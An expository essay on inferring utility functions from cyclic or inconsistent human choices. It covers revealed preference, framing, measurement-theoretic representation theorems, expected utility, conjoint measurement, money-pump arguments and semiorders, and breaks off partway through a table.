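# Inferring utilities from intransitive or inconsistent human choices

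## What is being inferred, and from what choices?

Economists, psychologists and decision theorists often describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the options the person prefers. Researchers seldom if ever observe these numbers directly, so they infer them from the choices people make in shops, surveys and laboratories. The inference is straightforward only when the choices fit a single ranking from best to worst, and often they do not. A person may choose a over b, b over c, and then c over a, or may switch from one dish to another because the waiter mentions a third that the person does not want. Economists have long studied what such choices show about a person's preferences and whether assigning numbers to those preferences is justified, and artificial intelligence researchers have taken up the problem more recently.

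### Preferences and utility

A preference relation records, for pairs of options, which one a person ranks at least as high as the other. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, liken it to the answers on a questionnaire. For each pair, such as tea and coffee, the person answers that she prefers tea, prefers coffee, or finds them equally desirable. Economists call the last answer indifference, and it means that she ranks each drink at least as high as the other. The relation records only order, so someone who loves tea and detests coffee gives the same answer as someone who slightly prefers tea.

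A preference relation is complete if it ranks every pair. A diner who can compare any two dishes on the menu has complete preferences over those dishes. Completeness fails for a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids at Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A relation is transitive if, whenever x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, x also ranks at least as high as z. Someone with transitive preferences who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as cocoa, must rank tea at least as high as cocoa. A relation that is both complete and transitive is a weak order, "weak" because it allows ties. Many textbooks define "preference relation" to include both conditions. Any discussion of inconsistency needs a wider sense of the phrase, in which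 a record can fail either condition and still be a record of someone's preferences.

The most important failure is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. Even careful choices can produce one. Suppose a tenant compares three flats on rent, size and distance from work, and always takes the flat that wins on two of the three. From best to worst, the flats rank a, b, c on rent; b, c, a on size; and c, a, b on distance. Flat a then beats b on rent and distance, b beats c on rent and size, and c beats a on size and distance. Osborne and Rubinstein use this pattern, known in voting theory as the Condorcet paradox, to show that combining three consistent rankings can produce a cycle.

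A weak order is easy to represent with numbers. Suppose a cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and a customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The numbers 1 to 2,000 can represent her ranking of the seats, with 2,000 for the leftmost seat in the back row. Any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. For a finite set of options, a representation theorem (a proof that numbers can represent, in a stated way, any relation with stated properties) guarantees that every weak order has such a utility function. No numbers can represent the tenant's preferences, because u(a) would have to exceed u(b), u(b) exceed u(c), and u(c) exceed u(a), so u(a) would exceed itself. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, explain the problem in terms of looking for a best option. Whichever option an observer proposes, the person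 judges another one better.

### Reading preferences off choices

Most of the theory starts from what people choose, rather than what they say about their options in a questionnaire. A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion, such as the dishes a kitchen can serve tonight. A choice function specifies the option chosen from every menu. Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a worker looking for a job, whose choice function would specify the job she takes if every job is open to her and the one she takes from any shorter list of offers. Real data rarely cover every menu, so an observer usually has to work from a handful.

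Revealed preference theory is the attempt to infer a preference relation from such data. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes the consumer case, in which a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was also affordable reveals a preference for the first. Paul Samuelson, who proposed the approach in 1938, wanted to define preference by choice and drop mental states from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have mostly not followed him that far; they use the approach to derive orderings from behaviour and to test whether the behaviour is consistent with an ordering.

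Preferences can be derived from choices in more than one way. Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, uses only choices from pairs, and counts x as strictly preferred to y if the person picks only x from the menu {x, y}. A looser method counts x as at least as good as y if the person picks x from any menu that also contains y. The two methods agree when the person chooses consistently but can give different answers when the person doesn't, as they do below.

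The standard test of consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that if a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y and turns down x when both are available. For example, a shopper who takes apples when pears are available should not take pears instead when plums are available too. When an observer knows the choice from every menu, the axiom holds exactly when the person always takes the top available option in a single complete and transitive ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein show how to recover that ranking for a person who picks exactly one option from each menu. The observer ranks the choice from the full menu first, removes it, ranks the choice from the remaining options second, and continues until every option is ranked.

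The ranking has to make the chosen option the single best one on the menu. If ties for best were allowed, indifference between all options would fit any behaviour, so no choices could fail the test.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

Choices can disagree by forming a cycle among pairs, as the tenant's do, or by changing when the menu grows. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. A got 48% of the choices and B got 52%. They then added camera C, which is worse than B on both measures. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68% and A's fell to 30%. Perhaps C drew attention to B, or perhaps B's superiority to C gave people a reason to pick B. Either way, many people ranked A and B differently because of an option they did not want.

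Such a change can be reasonable. In a story that Osborne and Rubinstein take from Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant picks salmon over steak, then changes to steak on learning that the kitchen also serves snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both but takes them as a sign of a good kitchen, where steak is the better order. If the observer lists "good steak" and "poor steak" as separate options, the inconsistency disappears. Manners can have the same effect. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would take it if there were also an orange. So part of what looks like inconsistency comes from how the observer lists the options. But an observer who may count the same dish as a different option whenever the menu changes can make any set of choices look consistent.

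The remaining kind involves the same menu presented differently. A frame is a circumstance that affects what a person chooses but is assumed not to affect their welfare. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) gives as examples the order of names on a ballot, an option that an online shop has ticked in advance, and a picture of a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue. The effect can be large. In another of Osborne and Rubinstein's online experiments, about 51% of some 4,000 people chose the first of two roulette wheels. The experimenters then described the same wheels with one colour on each split in two. This made it obvious that the second wheel was at least as good in every outcome, and 93% chose it.

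The observer has to judge what counts as a frame before inferring preferences. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying the term to information that bears on the merits of the options. For example, a matchmaker who recommends different men to two women is not showing a framing effect, because the two matches are different outcomes.

These kinds of inconsistency can occur separately. Schenone describes a shopper whose choices between pairs of fruit form a consistent ranking with dates at the bottom, but who is willing to take dates when all four fruits are on offer. One kind can also produce another. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare each of the 36 pairs that can be made from nine holiday packages. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 responses, and only 15% contained no violations of transitivity. The median respondent's answers were inconsistent on six of the 84 possible sets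 of three packages. A quarter of the respondents gave intransitive answers on a set in which two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost all of them said they were indifferent between the two descriptions, but compared a third package differently with each. An observer who saw only the answers would see this effect of framing as a failure of transitivity.

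### The example data

Four choices are enough to show most of the difficulty.

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {a, b} | a |
| {b, c} | b |
| {a, c} | c |
| {a, b, c} | a |

The choices from pairs form a cycle, with a chosen over b, b over c, and c over a. The person's choice also changes with the menu. She takes c from {a, c} but a from {a, b, c}. This breaks the weak axiom, since she chooses c over a on one occasion and a over c on another. The method of striking out options shows where her choices conflict. She picks a from the full menu and b from what remains, which gives the ranking a, b, c, under which she would pick a from {a, c}, but she picks c from that pair.

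Without the last row of the table, the data would not have violated the weak axiom, because no two options would have appeared together on more than one menu. But whatever the person chooses from {a, b, c}, another option beats it in a pair. Once the choice from the larger menu is recorded, a cycle among pairs therefore always implies a menu inconsistency, though a menu inconsistency can occur without a cycle. There are 24 possible choice functions on three options, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that a ranking can account for only six of them. Of the other 18, six contain a cycle among pairs, as the example data do. In the remaining 12, the pairwise choices form a ranking, but the choice from the full menu is not the top-ranked option.

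The two methods of deriving preferences also give different results here. If we use only the pairs, c is strictly better than a. If we use all four menus, a is at least as good as c (from the menu of three) and c is at least as good as a (from the menu of two), so the person is indifferent between them, while a remains better than b and b better than c. This removes the cycle of strict preferences but still violates transitivity, which requires a to be better than c.

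The data don't record how the options were presented, so we can't identify a framing effect from them, though one may have influenced the choices. If c was the default or was listed first when the person chose from {a, c}, the table would look the same.

### Two responses

One response is to treat consistency as a precondition for measuring utility. On this view, preferences, like lengths, can be measured with numbers only if they have the right structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson asked what it could mean to assign numbers to lengths if "longer than" were not transitive, and held that the same goes for "preferred to". By this reasoning, the choices in the example data have no utility function, and an analyst who writes one down anyway is measuring something other than the preferences the choices display.

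The other response is to assume that a consistent but unobserved ranking, called a latent preference, lies behind the inconsistent behaviour, and to estimate it using a model of how behaviour departs from it. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, imagine a man who sees his options in alphabetical order. On Mondays he takes c whenever he can, and otherwise a; on Fridays he takes a whenever he can, and otherwise c. His choices on each day fit a ranking, but the two rankings disagree about a and c. Suppose that he takes the first option that is good enough, and that his standards are higher on Mondays. On Monday he passed over a and took c, so c met a standard that a did not, and he must prefer c. His choice of a on Friday shows only that a met Friday's lower standard. Rubinstein and Salant formalise such a conjecture as a distortion function,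 which lists every ordering that a person with a given latent preference might display. The economists Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman take a related approach, in which several conflicting preferences within one person combine to produce the choice.

This second approach can produce a ranking where the measurement view cannot, but the ranking is only as reliable as the conjecture about which choices were mistakes. An analyst who treats the choice of c from {a, c} as a mistake gets the order a, b, c from the example data. If the analyst instead suspects that the person chose a from the full menu only because it came first, and discounts that choice, the remaining choices form a cycle with no top option.

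Inconsistent choices are a problem for welfare economists because neoclassical economics judges outcomes by how well they satisfy preferences, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) observe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. This standard does not clearly rank a and c for a person who prefers a to c in one setting and c to a in another. Decision analysts, who help clients such as hospitals and companies with hard decisions, face the problem whenever a client's answers conflict. Designers of AI systems that learn what people want face it too. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* is an early statement of the AI version. In it, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) wanted to give a very powerful machine goals that people would endorse on reflection, and saw inconsistent choice as an obstacle to extracting a utility function from a human being.

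Muehlhauser and Helm credit Nielsen and Jensen (2004) with the first computationally tractable algorithms for learning a utility function from possibly inconsistent behaviour. Those algorithms treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function, but Muehlhauser and Helm suggested that the deviations might not be random. Neuroscientists distinguish a goal-directed system in the brain, which values actions by their expected results, from a simpler one that repeats whatever worked before. If the goal-directed system is the more consistent of the two, people may have something like a "hidden" utility function that their behaviour only partly expresses, and researchers could try to predict when habit would determine behaviour instead. Muehlhauser and Helm presented this as a conjecture. They cited evidence that several valuation systems compete to control choice, but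 this does not establish that any one of them ranks its options without cycles.

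## What must an ordering satisfy before utility can measure it?

The comparison between preferences and lengths belongs to the representational theory of measurement, a general account of when numbers can represent something in the world. The theory began with the study of utility. *From Utility Measurement to the Representational Theory of Measurement* traces it to the philosopher Patrick Suppes's research at Stanford between 1953 and 1957. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) gave an early systematic statement of the theory in *Basic Measurement Theory*. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky developed it at much greater length in *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume appeared in 1971.

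### Matching objects with numbers

On this account, measurement starts with an observable relation among objects. A geologist can see which of two minerals scratches the other, and a carpenter can lay two rods side by side and see which sticks out. To measure the objects is to give each one a number so that a relation among the numbers, such as "greater than", matches the relation among the objects.

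Suppes and Zinnes divide measurement into two problems. The first is to prove a representation theorem for the observed relation. The second is to prove a uniqueness theorem, which establishes how far the numbers can change and still represent that relation.

The second problem has very different answers for hardness and length. On the Mohs scale of hardness, diamond gets 10, quartz 7 and calcite 3, because diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches calcite. The numbers 500, 8 and 1 would record the scratching equally well. With length, a carpenter can lay rods end to end, and the number for the joined rod has to be the sum of the numbers for its parts. Such numbers exist only if joining rods behaves like addition. For example, it must not matter which rod comes first, and attaching equal rods to two others must not change which is longer. Narens and Luce (1986) explain that such measures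 are unique once someone has chosen a unit, so lengths in feet differ from lengths in metres only by a constant factor.

Preferences look more like hardness than length. A person can rank tea above coffee, but no operation on drinks corresponds to laying rods end to end. According to Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, the physicist Norman Campbell thought that measurement in psychology was impossible because it requires a way of combining objects that behaves like addition, and psychologists had none. Much of the later theory is a reply to Campbell that derives numbers from other kinds of observation.

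A utility function's numbers must also match the person's preferences through the familiar relation "greater than or equal to". Without this requirement, an analyst could assign numbers even to the cycle in the example data, by labeling a, b and c as 1, 2 and 3 and defining a special relation in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. The labels would match the choices, but the analyst could learn nothing more about the person's preferences by doing ordinary arithmetic on them. Suppes and Zinnes point out that any finite set of observations fits some numerical system, so merely finding one achieves little.

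### The finite case

The notation x ≿ y means that x ranks at least as high as y. A utility function u represents this relation if x ≿ y holds exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the relation is a weak order.

If u represents the relation, then the relation must rank every pair and be transitive. It ranks every pair because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. It is transitive because if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z).

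Conversely, given a weak order, we can define u(x) as the number of options ranked no higher than x, including x itself.

- Suppose x ≿ y. By transitivity, x ranks at least as high as everything that y ranks at least as high as. So x's count is at least as large as y's, and u(x) ≥ u(y).
- Suppose instead that x ≿ y fails. By completeness, y ≿ x, so y's count includes everything in x's count. It also includes y itself, which x's count leaves out. So u(y) > u(x).

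Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y, as required.

Suppose a person likes tea best, finds coffee and cocoa equally good, and puts water last. The count gives these utilities:

| Drink | Ranks at least as high as | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | tea, coffee, cocoa, water | 4 |
| Coffee | coffee, cocoa, water | 3 |
| Cocoa | coffee, cocoa, water | 3 |
| Water | water | 1 |

No drink gets a 2, because of the tie. The larger gap above water does not mean that the person especially dislikes water.

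Applying the same count to the pairwise choices in the example data gives each option a 2, because each ranks at least as high as itself and one other. Equal numbers should mean indifference, but the person chose a over b. The proof breaks down where it uses transitivity. The person ranks a above b and b above c, but not a above c, so a's count leaves out c, which b's count includes. Incomplete preferences have no utility function either. Any numbers assigned to the pyramids and the giant panda would imply a ranking of the two, but the person could not rank them.

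### Infinitely many options

Economists often work with infinite sets of options, such as all possible combinations of bread and wine. Counting no longer works, because an option may rank above infinitely many others. A set is countable if its options can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Suppes and Zinnes prove that every weak order on a countable set still has a utility function.

Their proof assigns numbers to the options one at a time. The first gets 0. If the nth option ranks above all the earlier ones, it gets n, and if it ranks below them all, it gets −n. If it falls between earlier options, it gets a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours. Such a fraction always exists, because there is one between any two different numbers. Options that tie share a number.

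Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when the set of options is too large to list. The standard counterexample is the lexicographic ordering of the plane, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. For example, a car buyer might always prefer the safer car and consider comfort only when two cars are equally safe. Each car is a pair (s, k), where safety s and comfort k can be any real numbers. The buyer's preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. Suppes and Zinnes leave the proof, which takes four steps, as an exercise.

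1. Suppose a utility function u exists. At every level of safety s, the buyer prefers (s, 1) to (s, 0), so there is a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1).
2. Every gap contains a fraction. Pick one for each level of safety.
3. A safer car wins whatever its comfort, so the gap for a higher level of safety lies entirely above the gap for a lower one. Therefore no two levels share a fraction.
4. Every real number now has a fraction of its own. But the fractions form a countable set and the real numbers do not, so this is impossible.

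The exact requirement for an infinite set is that some countable set of options separates the rest, meaning that whenever y is better than x, some option in the countable set ranks at least as high as x and no higher than y. The car buyer's preferences fail this test because any car that ranks between (s, 0) and (s, 1) has safety s, so the separating set would need a different car for every real number s.

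In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu gave a condition that is easier to interpret. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x is better than y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y. Debreu proved that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over bundles of goods have at least one continuous utility function, meaning one that never jumps when the bundle changes slightly. The car buyer's preferences are not continuous. The car (5, 1) is better than (5, 0), but (4.999, 1) is worse than (5, 0), and so is any car (a, 1) with a below 5, however close.

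Psychologists often use a related condition called solvability, which requires exact matches to exist. *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık, 2022) works out how the two conditions are connected, and also uses the lexicographic ordering as a counterexample. A car at (0, 1) is worse than one at (1/3, 0). If its safety improves gradually until it reaches (1/2, 1), it becomes the better car, but it is never exactly as good as (1/3, 0) along the way.

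### How much the numbers mean

Suppes and Zinnes prove the uniqueness theorem that any two utility functions for the same weak order differ only by an order-preserving transformation. Scales differ in how wide a range of transformations they allow.

| Scale | Changes that leave it equally good | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that preserves order | hardness, utility from a ranking |
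| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | mass, length |
| Absolute | none | the number of people in a room |

Suppes and Zinnes call a numerical statement meaningful if these permitted changes never alter whether it is true. Suppose the temperature was 100°F yesterday and is 110°F today. The ratio is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, where the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3. So "10% hotter" is not meaningful on either scale. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the temperatures on three days are 60, 79 and 99°F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second, whether measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius.

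Averages of ordinal utilities fail this test. We can apply numbers from Luce and Suppes to someone choosing between two plans for three dinners. The person ranks six possible dinners, and an analyst assigns them utilities from 1 for the worst to 6 for the best. A second analyst assigns 1, 2, 2.1, 5, 6 and 6.1, which keep the same order.

| | First plan | Second plan | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
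| First analyst | 1, 4, 5 (average 3.33) | 2, 3, 6 (average 3.67) | second plan |
| Second analyst | 1, 5, 6 (average 4) | 2, 2.1, 6.1 (average 3.4) | first plan |

Both analysts have represented the person's ranking correctly, but they disagree about which plan has the higher average, and nothing in the ranking can settle the disagreement. Comparing medians avoids this problem, because both analysts agree that the middle dinner of the first plan ranks above the middle dinner of the second.

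On an interval scale, we can meaningfully compare averages because a change of scale affects both in the same way. Some other comparisons can change from true to false when the scale changes. Suppes and Zinnes consider the statement that two temperatures add up to more than a third. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the statement is true, since 1 + 2 is more than 2. If the zero point moves up by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the statement is false.

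Some economic assumptions, such as diminishing marginal utility, need more than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale. Diminishing marginal utility means that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. *Compromises Between Cardinality and Ordinality in Preference Theory and Social Choice* shows that this assumption is enough to justify the utilitarian recommendations on redistribution that economists usually base on a full interval scale.

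### Interval scales from lotteries

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained an interval scale in 1947 by considering preferences over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome, such as 70% to a trip to Paris and 30% to staying at home. Their theorem assumes that preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. Under the last axiom, independence, a preference between two lotteries must stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Someone who prefers Paris to Rome must then prefer a coin toss between Paris and home to a coin toss between Rome and home.

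We measure utilities by finding where a person is indifferent between two options. If Paris is her best outcome and home her worst, we can give them utilities of 1 and 0. We then offer her a choice between Rome for certain and a gamble that gives her Paris with some probability and home otherwise, and adjust the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Paris is 80%, Rome has a utility of 0.8.

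We can use this number to predict her other choices. Consider a coin toss between Rome and home. By independence, she can replace Rome with the lottery she finds equally good, which leaves her with a 40% chance of Paris and a 60% chance of home. So she must prefer the coin toss to a lottery with only a 30% chance of Paris and home otherwise. In general, she ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.

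The values of 1 and 0 were arbitrary. If Paris were 110 and home were 10, Rome would be 90. On either scale, the step from home to Rome is four times the step from Rome to Paris, and this ratio is meaningful. But it describes how the person gambles, which doesn't mean she would enjoy the first step four times as much, because a strong dislike of risk could produce the same ratio.

Luce and Suppes note that the method also requires the lotteries' numerical probabilities to be given in advance. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage removed this limitation by deriving both utilities and personal probabilities from preferences among actions with uncertain results. Psychologists have since devised many experiments that cast doubt on the axioms or on expected utility itself.

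### Additive scales from trade-offs

Conjoint measurement obtains an interval scale without using choices between gambles. Debreu developed it in 1960, and the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed it independently in 1964. It applies when options vary on two or more attributes and a person trades one off against another. If a tenant compares flats on rent and travel time, for example, the aim is to find a function for each attribute such that ordering the flats by the sum of the two functions always matches the tenant's ranking.

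Travel time can be used to measure the utility of changes in rent. Suppose the tenant finds a flat at £1,000 a month with a 40-minute journey exactly as good as one at £1,070 with a 30-minute journey. The rise from £1,000 to £1,070 then lowers her utility by as much as the shorter journey raises it. Suppose she also finds £1,070 with 40 minutes exactly as good as £1,120 with 30 minutes. The rise from £1,070 to £1,120 then lowers her utility by the same amount, so the two increases are equal steps in utility, though one is £70 and the other £50. Repeating this procedure produces a scale of equal steps.

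The method works only if the tenant's preferences form a weak order and satisfy independence. Independence here means that her ranking of two rents does not depend on the travel time the flats share, and her ranking of two travel times does not depend on the rent they share. *Unique nontransitive additive conjoint measurement on finite sets* (1990) studies a version of the method that drops transitivity, which a weak order requires.

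With two attributes, a further requirement is the Thomsen condition. Take three rents r, s and t, and three travel times x, y and z. If (r, z) is exactly as good as (t, y), and (t, x) is exactly as good as (s, z), then (r, x) must be exactly as good as (s, y). To see why, let f be the utility of rent and g the utility of travel time. The two indifferences mean that

f(r) + g(z) = f(t) + g(y)

f(t) + g(x) = f(s) + g(z)

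Adding the equations and cancelling f(t) and g(z) leaves f(r) + g(x) = f(s) + g(y). A tenant who violates the condition cannot have additive utilities. The theorem also requires solvability, so that the exact matches exist, and an Archimedean axiom, so that enough equal steps eventually exceed any difference. The resulting functions are unique except for a shared unit and a separate zero point for each.

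### Which requirements can choices refute?

Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, calls a theory falsifiable if some finite set of observations is incompatible with it. The absence of cycles is falsifiable in this sense, since the three pairwise choices in the example data refute it. Transitivity is a claim about every three options and completeness is a claim about every pair, so a single counterexample refutes either. Incompleteness is harder to detect in practice, because an experimenter who makes people pick one option from each pair will never record that someone could not rank the two.

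No finite set of choices can refute the requirement of a countable separating set. Dale proves that adding this requirement to a theory of preference produces no new observable consequences if the theory's axioms are first-order, which roughly means that they refer to individual options and not to sets of them. By a standard result in logic, any finite pattern of preferences that such a theory allows also occurs in a version of the theory with only countably many options, where the separating set can contain every option. The proof makes precise an argument by the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who describes the requirement as a drawback we have to accept for a convenient mathematical model.

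No utility function represents the car buyer's preferences over all possible cars, but an observer will only ever see her choose among finitely many of them. A utility function that gives enough weight to safety will fit all of those choices.

Continuity over lotteries is similarly hard to refute. Suppose someone turns down £100 if it comes with a one in a million chance of death. She may refuse any risk of death for £100, which would violate the axiom, or she may accept a risk of one in a billion. However many gambles she refuses, a smaller risk remains untested. Luce and Suppes describe the Archimedean axiom as not directly testable.

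Technical axioms can matter to the data. Ghosh and colleagues quote Köbberling and Wakker's warning that it is not clear what continuity implies for finite data sets beyond the solvability it guarantees. Solvability itself can have refutable consequences when it is combined with other axioms. With three or more attributes, solvability and a suitably general form of independence together imply the Thomsen condition, which a few judgements of indifference can refute. Independence alone does not imply it. A tenant might prefer any flat with a garden to any flat without one, and then trade off rent and travel time in a way that violates the Thomsen condition. Her preferences could still satisfy independence, but they violate solvability, which requires some intermediate amount of garden that would exactly offset a lower rent.

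## Why does a cycle defeat a utility scale, and what weaker scales survive?

No utility function fits the pairwise choices in the example data, for the same reason that none fits the tenant's preferences among flats. Choosing a over b and b over c requires u(a) > u(b) > u(c), but choosing c over a requires u(c) > u(a). This proof relies only on "greater than" being transitive for numbers, so it works for a cycle of any length.

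A cycle of strict preferences also rules out a weaker scale, which gives preferred options higher numbers without requiring that every higher number indicate a preference. Incomplete preferences can have such a scale. Someone who cannot compare the pyramids with the giant panda, for example, has no preference between them for the numbers to contradict. For a finite set of options, such a scale exists exactly when there are no cycles of strict preference.

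To rank the three options, an analyst must treat at least one of the three pairwise choices as a mistake. Three of the possible rankings require only one mistake each.

| Ranking, best first | Pairwise choice it contradicts | Choice of a from {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | c over a | fits |
| b, c, a | a over b | does not fit |
| c, a, b | b over c | does not fit |

The other three possible rankings each contradict two of the pairwise choices. The pairwise choices don't favour any of the three rankings in the table over the others. If we rename a as b, b as c and c as a, the pairwise choices stay the same, so a method that ignores the names of the options has to treat those three rankings alike. The choice from the full menu breaks the tie in favour of a, b, c, but only if that choice is as trustworthy as the pairwise ones.

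### The money pump

One could dismiss the problem by arguing that a rational person would not have cyclic preferences, so a theory of rational choice can ignore them. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes Mr. S., whose department offers him three jobs: full professor at $5,000 (a), associate professor at $5,500 (b) or assistant professor at $6,000 (c). He prefers a to b and b to c, because the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers c to a, because the extra $1,000 is worth more to him than the difference in rank.

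Davidson and his co-authors object that these preferences make a rational choice impossible, since whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. They add that the head of department can exploit him with what philosophers call a money pump. If Mr. S. has job c, the head can charge him $25 to exchange it for b, another $25 to exchange b for a, and then offer to sell him c again.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the money pump assumes that the options can be combined with money and that there is always some sum Mr. S. would pay for each exchange, however much he has already paid. He could escape by refusing to pay anything, but then it is unclear in what sense he prefers one job to another.

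A better reply is that Mr. S. can look ahead. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers someone who starts with option a and knows he will be offered c for a, then b for c, then a for b plus a small fee. He would accept the last offer, so accepting the second would leave him with a minus the fee, which he likes less than c. He therefore accepts only the first offer, keeps c, and pays nothing.

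Foresight does not help if the exploiter makes the offers in a different order. Suppose Mr. S. has a and knows that he will get these offers, one at a time, until he accepts one:

1. Pay a small fee and keep a.
2. Exchange a for b.
3. Exchange a for c.

If Mr. S. reaches the third offer, he will accept it, because he prefers c to a. At the second offer, he is therefore choosing between b and c, and he takes b. At the first, he is choosing between a minus the fee and b. If the fee is small enough, he pays it, although he could have kept a without paying by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson shows that the same method works on longer cycles. Each choice this reasoning recommends ends the series, so Mr. S. does not have to predict how he would behave after an irrational choice.

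Mr. S. might instead resolve at the start to refuse every offer, and stick to that plan. Gustafsson objects that Mr. S. still prefers c to a when the third offer arrives, and that it is irrational to choose against his own preference. If making the plan changed his preferences so that he now prefers a to c, he escaped the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences.

The disagreement is about whether past offers can matter to a rational choice. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still open matter, and so treats the chance to keep a for free as a sunk cost once it has gone. Someone who rejects this assumption can keep cyclic preferences without losing money.

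The argument also covers only some failures of transitivity. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) points out that the classic version applies to cycles of strict preference, not to someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but prefers x to z. She might swap x for y and y for z, and then pay to get x back, but indifference doesn't require her to make the swaps. Mongin discusses an earlier attempt by Gustafsson to close this gap by replacing the options with lotteries.

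Even a successful money pump argument would not produce a utility scale. It would show that Mr. S. should give up at least one of his three preferences, but not which one. It also would not show that real people have no cyclic preferences, and an analyst with a record of cyclic choices still could not assign utilities to the options.

### Redescribing the options

Another way to dismiss the problem is to deny that the same options appear in each choice. Davidson and his co-authors do this in answering the objection that someone may prefer x to y and y to z today, but z to x tomorrow. They say that x today and x tomorrow are different alternatives, so there is no cycle.

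We can do the same with menus. Suppose "b when a is on offer" is a different option from "b when c is on offer". The three pairwise choices then involve six options:

| Chosen (utility 1) | Rejected (utility 0) |
|---|---|
| a when b is on offer | b when a is on offer |
| b when c is on offer | c when b is on offer |
| c when a is on offer | a when c is on offer |

These utilities fit all three choices, but the method would have worked whatever the person chose. If she had picked a over c, we would have swapped the two entries in the last row. Choices can violate transitivity only if some options appear in more than one comparison. Under this description each option appears in only one, so transitivity rules out no possible choices. We also can't use the utilities to predict a choice from a new menu, because every option on it is new.

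Some redescriptions are reasonable, however. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He has the last preference because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would make him a coward, and he dislikes that. Splitting "staying at home" into "home as a coward" and "home without cowardice" removes the cycle.

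Gustafsson's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care about cowardice, but not merely about which other option was available. This makes transitivity testable again. For example, an injury might give the man a good excuse for not climbing. Since he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home to mountaineering. If he doesn't, the new description has not removed the cycle.

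The drawback is that the analyst has to decide which differences are worth caring about, and cannot do so from choices alone. Gustafsson acknowledges that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory. In the example data, the options are only letters, so we have no grounds for saying that c means something different when b is also on the menu.

### Semiorders: differences too small to notice

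If neither argument removes the cycle, the remaining option is to use a weaker scale. The smallest change is to stop requiring indifference to be transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between each cup and the next but clearly prefer the cup with no sugar to the one with 999 grains.

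*Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) develops a theory of preferences like these. In its simplest form, a person prefers x to y when u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than a fixed threshold, and is indifferent when the difference is within the threshold. The resulting relation is a semiorder. Luce also allowed the threshold to vary with the level of utility.

Suppose x, y and z have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the threshold is 1.5. The person is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, since each pair differs by only 1, but she prefers x to z, which differ by 2. Strict preference is still transitive. If a's utility exceeds b's by more than 1.5, and b's exceeds c's by more than 1.5, then a's exceeds c's by more than 3. So a semiorder never contains a cycle of strict preferences.

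A utility scale with a threshold for noticing differences can still account for cyclic choices if the person had to choose even when she noticed no difference. With the same threshold, three ways of assigning the utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit the pairs in the example data.

| u(a) | u(b) | u(c) | Pairwise choice that shows a preference | Can she choose a from {a, b, c}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | a over b | yes |
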